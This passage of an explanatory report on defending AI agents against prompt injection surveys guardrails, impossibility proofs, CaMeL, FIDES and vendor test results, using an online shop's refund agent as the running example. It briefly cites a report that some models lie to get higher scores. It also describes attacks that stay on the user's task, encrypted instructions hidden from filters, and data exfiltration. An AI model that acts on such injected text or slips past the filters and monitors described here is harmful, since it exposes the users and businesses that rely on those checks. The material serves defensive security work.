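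Knowing the task could still help a detector. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe adding the user's goal, so its developers may not have trained it for that. The two language models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Liu had compressed them to save memory. PromptArmor's results suggest that a larger model would do better. But comparing an attack with the task should help most when the two have little in common, and that is true of most of AgentDojo's attacks.

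An attack that presents itself as a step of the task is harder. Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to refund every customer whose parcel the courier lost last week, and the assistant finds these passages in the inbox:

| Passage in an email | Does it conflict with the employee's task? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| A request to send someone the customer list | Yes | The task itself |
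| A claim that the shop pays double for lost parcels | Not obviously | The shop's refund policy |
| A new bank account for a customer's refund | No | The customer's account, or a call to the customer |
| A false report that a parcel never arrived | No | The courier's records |

Knowing the task is enough to identify only the first passage as an attack. In the other three, the attacker wants the assistant to do what the employee asked, but for the wrong amount, account or customer.

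A stricter guardrail could block any step the employee didn't mention, but people use agents to avoid spelling out every step, and genuine documents often supply the missing ones. A lenient guardrail such as AlignmentCheck allows anything reasonably related to the task, so it would let through an attack that stays on topic. A better model could judge more accurately how closely a step is related, but that wouldn't establish whether the shop really pays double.

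Nor does knowing the task stop an attacker who can tie the injected instruction to it, as the adaptive attacks on MELON did.

A guardrail with access to the refund policy and the courier's records could resolve more of these cases. It would then be checking facts as well as interpreting text, and a database lookup would check many of those facts more cheaply and reliably than a language model.

### A filter can't predict what every program will do

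Even a detector with all the relevant facts has limited computing power. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies two mathematical arguments to filters meant to stop language models from receiving or producing forbidden content.

One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem states that for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever sending out a password, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

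The usual proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists. For any program P that never sends out a password, we can write a new program that runs P and then sends one out. The new program sends the password only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

A prompt or an answer can contain a program, and no filter can correctly judge, for every program, whether running it would do harm. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify. The shop could refuse all code, since its customers have no reason to send any.

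The other argument does apply to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may be able to decode the answer, but the filter doesn't know which code was used.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden.

Under these assumptions, a filter must allow either every output or none. If it forbids a text B, then for any other text A, some reversible code turns B into A. The model could have produced A by encoding B, so the filter must forbid A too.

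The result depends heavily on how strictly it defines "forbidden". Hardly anyone would expect a filter to block a weather report because it might, in some code, spell out a password. A filter could still be useful if it only had to catch likely codes. The theorem also concerns filters that judge an output without its input, and Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to filters that examine both. In an indirect injection, the attacker must be able to receive the output as well as influence the model.

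Glukhov and colleagues also consider a user who makes many separate requests. If a filter allows at least two different answers, the user could in theory get a forbidden text out of a cooperative model one bit at a time, using one answer for 0 and the other for 1. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 requests, so limiting the number of requests could prevent this without any need to interpret them.

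### Instructions that take too long to uncover

The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns an input filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is some model, and some way of generating malicious prompts for it, such that the filter can't tell the malicious prompts from the harmless ones.

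The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known kind, the solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known practical method is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help.

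Whoever sets the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, which is 3 × 11. Squaring ten times gives 16. The setter can instead calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 20, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is then 2^4, or 16. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small, but a real puzzle uses an n hundreds of digits long and can require billions of squarings.

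The proof then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a malicious instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random digits.
2. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose each word. The attacker gives it these digits instead, so it writes a prompt that looks just like its harmless ones.
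3. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't do better than chance. The encrypted web page described earlier, which led Grok to leak data, exploited a similar difference between what a filter and a model can do, but without a puzzle.

Letting the filter edit prompts doesn't remove the problem in principle. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for these filters, assuming that a hidden signal can survive the edits. They acknowledge that the existing methods for embedding such signals all lack a complete proof of security.

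A related theorem about outputs covers filters that run for longer than the model, but its definition of harm depends on solving a puzzle. The theorem could matter if a model wrote a business plan whose bad consequences nobody could foresee, but it has little bearing on whether the shop should pay a particular refund.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about inputs proves that a vulnerable model exists, not that any model on the market is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it found, and they describe its behaviour as contrived. They argue that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million in a digital currency. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make this particular attack likely, because detectors already fail against ordinary sentences and attackers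 have little need for cryptography.

The theorem also does not limit how many ordinary attacks a filter can catch. A detector could stop every injection written so far and still fail to recognise the prompts in the proof.

Narrow applications can avoid the problem. The proof applies only when harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle and an encrypted message. An eight-digit order number has only 100 million possible values, or less than 27 bits of information, which is far too little for a secure puzzle. Glukhov and colleagues also note that developers can restrict a model to inputs and outputs approved in advance, though this makes the model less useful. The shop could restrict inputs this way with a refund form that accepts only an order number and a reason from a list, but not with an inbox that accepts free text.

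The main theorem also doesn't cover a guardrail as capable as the model, because such a guardrail would have time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove two further results that do cover it, but only when the model holds a secret key and cooperates with the attacker. An ordinary model tricked by a prompt injection has no such key and isn't working with the attacker. Ball and colleagues' results apply only to filters outside the model, so they don't cover detectors that read its internal activations, like Fomin's classifiers. However, Fomin's results on unfamiliar datasets show that access to activations alone doesn't make a detector accurate.

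Ball and colleagues object that if a trustworthy guardrail could match the model, the developer might as well use the guardrail to do the work. This objection is strong when the developer distrusts the model itself, but weaker for prompt injection, where the same model can do the work and act as the guardrail, as GPT-4.1 did in the PromptArmor tests.

Using an equally capable guardrail means paying for at least one more call to a large model each time the agent reads something. The guardrail also reads the attacker's text, so an injection could hijack it too. However capable it is, it still needs the courier's records to determine whether the parcel arrived.

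## What limits the damage when guardrails and routers both fail?

The obvious remedy for an unreliable guardrail is to add another one. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. For filters A, B and C, the general formula is

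P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Filters trained on similar attack datasets tend to miss the same attacks, which raises the second and third factors. An attacker who adapts raises them further by searching for text that every filter misses. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones.

Another filter should help more if it uses different information. LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2, which reads incoming text, with AlignmentCheck, which follows the agent's actions. Prompt Guard 2 alone cut the attack success rate to 43% of its original level. With AlignmentCheck alone, 2.9% of attacks succeeded. If their errors had been independent, using both would have cut the rate to about 1.2% (0.43 × 2.9%). The measured rate was 1.75%, so the two checks missed more of the same attacks than independent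 checks would have, even though they use different information.

False alarms also add up. Three filters that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag about 3% if their errors are independent, so the online shop would hold up about 150 of its 5,000 genuine emails a day instead of 50. Blocking a text also deprives the agent of any useful information it contained. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which a detector called PromptGuard threw out every document it flagged. Under one attack, the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

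### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Real attempts are rarely independent, because attacks succeed easily against some targets and hardly ever against others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 1%, but after 200 tries on each target, it would have succeeded at least once against only about 49% of them.

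Test results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows the rates expected if the attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

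Opus 4.5 therefore held out much better than the simple formula predicts, but a patient attacker still succeeded in most cases.

Filters and better training make each attack less likely to succeed. Other designs limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack, even if nothing detects it. Locking the agent's tools or plan before it reads untrusted content limits which actions an attacker can trigger, but usually leaves the attacker some control over the details, such as who receives an email.

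### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged LLM takes the user's instructions and calls the tools but never reads untrusted content, such as emails and web pages. A quarantined LLM reads that content but has no tools.

The two models communicate through ordinary software. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can output an instruction to display $email-summary-1 to the user, and the software fills in the text. The privileged model receives only the name, so an injection in the summary can't reach it.

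The shop's reader has no tools either, but the agent that issues refunds reads the summary itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the pattern two years later. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The software then carries out the steps as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

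### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds a check on every value that passes between the tools. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
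3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, called capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

In Bob's case, the address came from the meeting notes, so its tag marks it as untrusted. The policy might let the assistant read any notes but send email only to addresses the user already trusts. If the quarantined model returns an unfamiliar address, the interpreter prompts the user before sending the email. This works even when the injection fully controls the quarantined model's output, because the interpreter applies the policy using the tags, without analysing the text's meaning.

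Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees. He also describes a privacy benefit. Extracting a fact from an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which keeps the emails from the company that runs the larger model.

### The late-parcel email under CaMeL

CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from, and a stranger's email can't be one. Suppose the shop's manager gives a standing instruction: for each email about a missing parcel, find the order, refund it if the courier lists the parcel as lost, and reply to the customer. The privileged model might turn this into the following program:

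```
email  = get_email()
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", email)
order  = find_order(number)
if courier_status(order) == "lost":
    refund(order, amount=order.price)
send_reply(email.sender, order.status)
```

Now the email about the late parcel arrives, with its injected claim that the company has agreed to refund an earlier order.

1. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as a stranger's text. The policy always allows reading.
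2. The quarantined model reads the email. Suppose the injection fools it, and it returns the number of the earlier order. The interpreter checks that the answer looks like an order number and tags it as coming from a stranger.
3. The software looks up the number and finds nothing, because the order never existed. The program stops and passes the email to an employee.

The claim that somebody agreed to a refund has no effect, because no line of the program depends on it. The attacker could try other things, and the results depend on the shop's rules as well as on CaMeL:

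| What the sender tries to get | What happens |
|---|---|
| A refund on another customer's order | A rule compares the order's owner with the verified sender, and the interpreter refuses |
| Double the price | The program takes the amount from the order record, never from the email |
| Payment to a new bank account | The refund tool pays only the card that the customer used |
| The customer list | The program has no step that fetches it |
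| A refund for a parcel that arrived, but that the courier lists as lost | The shop pays |

In the last row, every check passes even though the courier's record is wrong. Tracking where data came from cannot reveal that a trusted source is mistaken, or that a customer is lying about something nobody recorded. Shops faced this kind of fraud before they used language models, and they still need the same remedies.

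The first row depends entirely on a rule that someone at the shop had to write. CaMeL tags the order number as a stranger's, but it has no built-in rule that the shop refunds only the person who placed the order. The program is also rigid, so a customer who mentions a lost parcel and asks to change a delivery address gets help only with the parcel.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply similar checks to an agent that plans as it goes. Their system, a research project at Microsoft called FIDES, gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data x and y, the software works out the labels of the result:

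- The result is untrusted if x or y is untrusted.
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists remain. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

The software checks the labels before each tool call and applies two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. A message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The second rule stops the agent from sending confidential data to people who shouldn't have it, even if an injection has influenced the agent.

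Under these rules, once an ordinary agent reads one email from outside, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and it can no longer act. FIDES therefore hides untrusted values from the planning model by storing them in named variables, as the dual-LLM pattern does, and leaves trusted values visible.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the hidden text contains. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model reads the emails and outputs yes or no. If yes, it extracts the date and participants into another hidden variable, which the software passes to the calendar. The planning model receives only the yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction, so the developer can reasonably let it affect what the agent does.

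A yes or no can still be worth money to an attacker. If the shop asked the quarantined model whether a customer deserves a refund, an injection would only have to turn a no into a yes. The restricted answer is safe only if the shop can tolerate the harm an attacker could do by choosing it.

The labels have other gaps. FIDES tracks the data an agent passes on, but someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something confidential. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. An injected email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the agent will then send to the right person.

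### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the strongest version of the benchmark's standard attack. The first column of figures shows the number of successful attacks, and the others show the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
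| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped the attacks for both kinds of agent. Hiding the untrusted data mainly lets the agent finish more work under those policies, about 8 percentage points more on average. The advantage rose to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o often confused the variables, but both models are old, and a newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

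A better model won't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the labels are supposed to stop a file that an outsider could have written from controlling a payment. Costa and colleagues count about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as ones where the agent's next steps depend on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

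The zeros also need qualification, because AgentDojo's own checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected the recorded successes for every agent and removed those they considered harmless or wrongly scored. In some, the software had blocked the tool call but the benchmark counted it anyway. In others, the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message with no link and nothing confidential in it. The result therefore shows only that no attack broke the policies, and does not rule out attacks that had some permitted effect.

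They also marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This tests on its own whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a developer has no list of where attacks will appear. If the shop labelled product reviews as trusted because its own database stores them, an injection in a review would pass every check.

### Rules that refuse by default

Some of the most useful rules don't need labels. An action policy can compare a proposed tool call with facts the software already has, and refuse anything the developer hasn't explicitly allowed. Listing forbidden actions instead would require the developer to think of every harmful one in advance.

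The shop might let its agent refund each order only once, to the original card, and for no more than the customer paid. It might also cap automatic refunds at £600 a day and require an employee to approve any refund above £30. Attackers can then take at most £600 a day through automatic refunds, however many emails they send. A filter can't limit losses this way, because the shop's expected losses grow with the number of attempts.

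The rules have to run in code that the model can't override, which may not have been true of the four policies in *False Floors*.

A rule can also allow too much. For example, EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft domain on the browser's approved list. The developer has to get another rule right for each new tool or partner company, and revise old rules when the business changes.

The CaMeL paper lists the need for users to write and maintain security policies among the system's main limitations. Willison is nervous about any design that leaves this work to ordinary users. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system for Amazon's cloud services.

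### Asking a person

When the rules can't settle a case, the software can ask a human. This works well if the questions are rare and the person has the facts needed to answer them. Otherwise people get used to approving everything, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Suppose an employee has to approve 400 refunds a day, two of which are fraudulent. At a minute each, this takes nearly seven hours. An employee who clicks "approve" every time will be right 99.5% of the time but will stop neither fraud. If the shop's rules settle 380 of the cases, the employee has time to check the courier's record for each of the remaining 20.

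Even experts make mistakes when tired. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues add that an attacker may target the person directly by getting the agent to present a harmful action convincingly. The shop's approval screen should therefore show the original email and the order record, not just the agent's explanation of why the customer deserves a refund, because the agent may have taken that explanation from the attacker.

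### Google's layers

Developers now combine most of these measures. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes the protections around Gemini when it browses, runs code and works with a user's files. The tasks run on isolated virtual machines in Google's cloud, and the checks come at several points:

| When | What happens | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the planning model reads outside content | Classifiers scan web pages, emails, files and search results for injections | Meaning |
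| While the model reads | Further checks look for signs of injection | Meaning |
| Before Gemini opens a link or sends data out | Rules restrict which addresses it may contact | Ordinary code |
| Before it runs a command or edits a file | "Policy Guardian" passes routine operations and blocks destructive ones, and an LLM judges the doubtful cases | Both |
| Before it changes anything on a website or in an app | "Action Safety Agent" compares the action with the user's request and the steps so far | Meaning, then the user if the stakes are high |
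| At a sign-in page | The user takes over the browser | The user |

Much of this defence still relies on semantic guardrails, which run when input arrives and again just before an action. Google says it has rules on links because no detector catches every injection. If a detector misses one, the rules still stop it from sending data to a forbidden address.

Action Safety Agent resembles Meta's AlignmentCheck and is probably also weak against attacks that stay close to the user's task. Google limits the damage by asking the user to confirm actions with serious effects, even if the user has chosen "always allow" for that site. It doesn't ask for confirmation during routine research, which should reduce approval fatigue. Google says it tests all the layers together, with injections planted in documents, emails and web pages, but its post gives no success rates.

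### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes more figures, but they all come from its own tests with attacks it chose. They therefore measure how much the safeguards help under those conditions, and can't be compared directly with figures for Google's or OpenAI's products.

| Claude model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a browser | Each attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
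| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Anthropic also reports that an earlier set of safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model: Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a 2.4% rate with them, well below the rate for unprotected Opus 4.5.

VentureBeat took the Opus 4.8 figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card (the report published with a new model). The attacks on Opus 4.8 may have been much stronger, so its higher rate without safeguards doesn't mean it was worse than Opus 4.5. On the later test, each generation improved on the one before it, starting from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

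The bottom row matters most to a shop with a public email address. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in more than half of cases even with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attack without any safeguards. An agent's environment can therefore matter more than the filters around it.

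Newer models do far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true success rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.8%, and it could be higher for unfamiliar scenarios or attacks.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison with other models, in which the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark.

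OpenAI has also concentrated on training. In December 2025 it gave the browser agent in Atlas a model trained against new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but warned that the threat would persist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its earlier system card for GPT-5.5 was narrower than Anthropic's. VentureBeat found that the card covered only attacks through connected services, and that the attacks used were ones OpenAI already knew.

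### Training on the same attack many times

Training a model against known attacks can leave it open to others, just as similar filters stacked together can all miss the same attack. Help Net Security reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other.

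The test is small, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers think this is because an attacking tool that finds a successful trick keeps rewording it, so the model is trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks. They built a system called PIPETTE that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request.

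After the training, standard AgentDojo attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than before the training.

### An independent comparison

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that doesn't rely on developers' own reports. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* puts the rate of success within 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

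Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last, so the partnership doesn't seem to have helped it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers have begun to use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

A shop that runs its own open model may therefore start with an agent that a determined attacker can usually control. If that agent can only refund real orders to the original card, up to £600 a day, the shop knows the most it can lose through refunds even before measuring how often attacks succeed.
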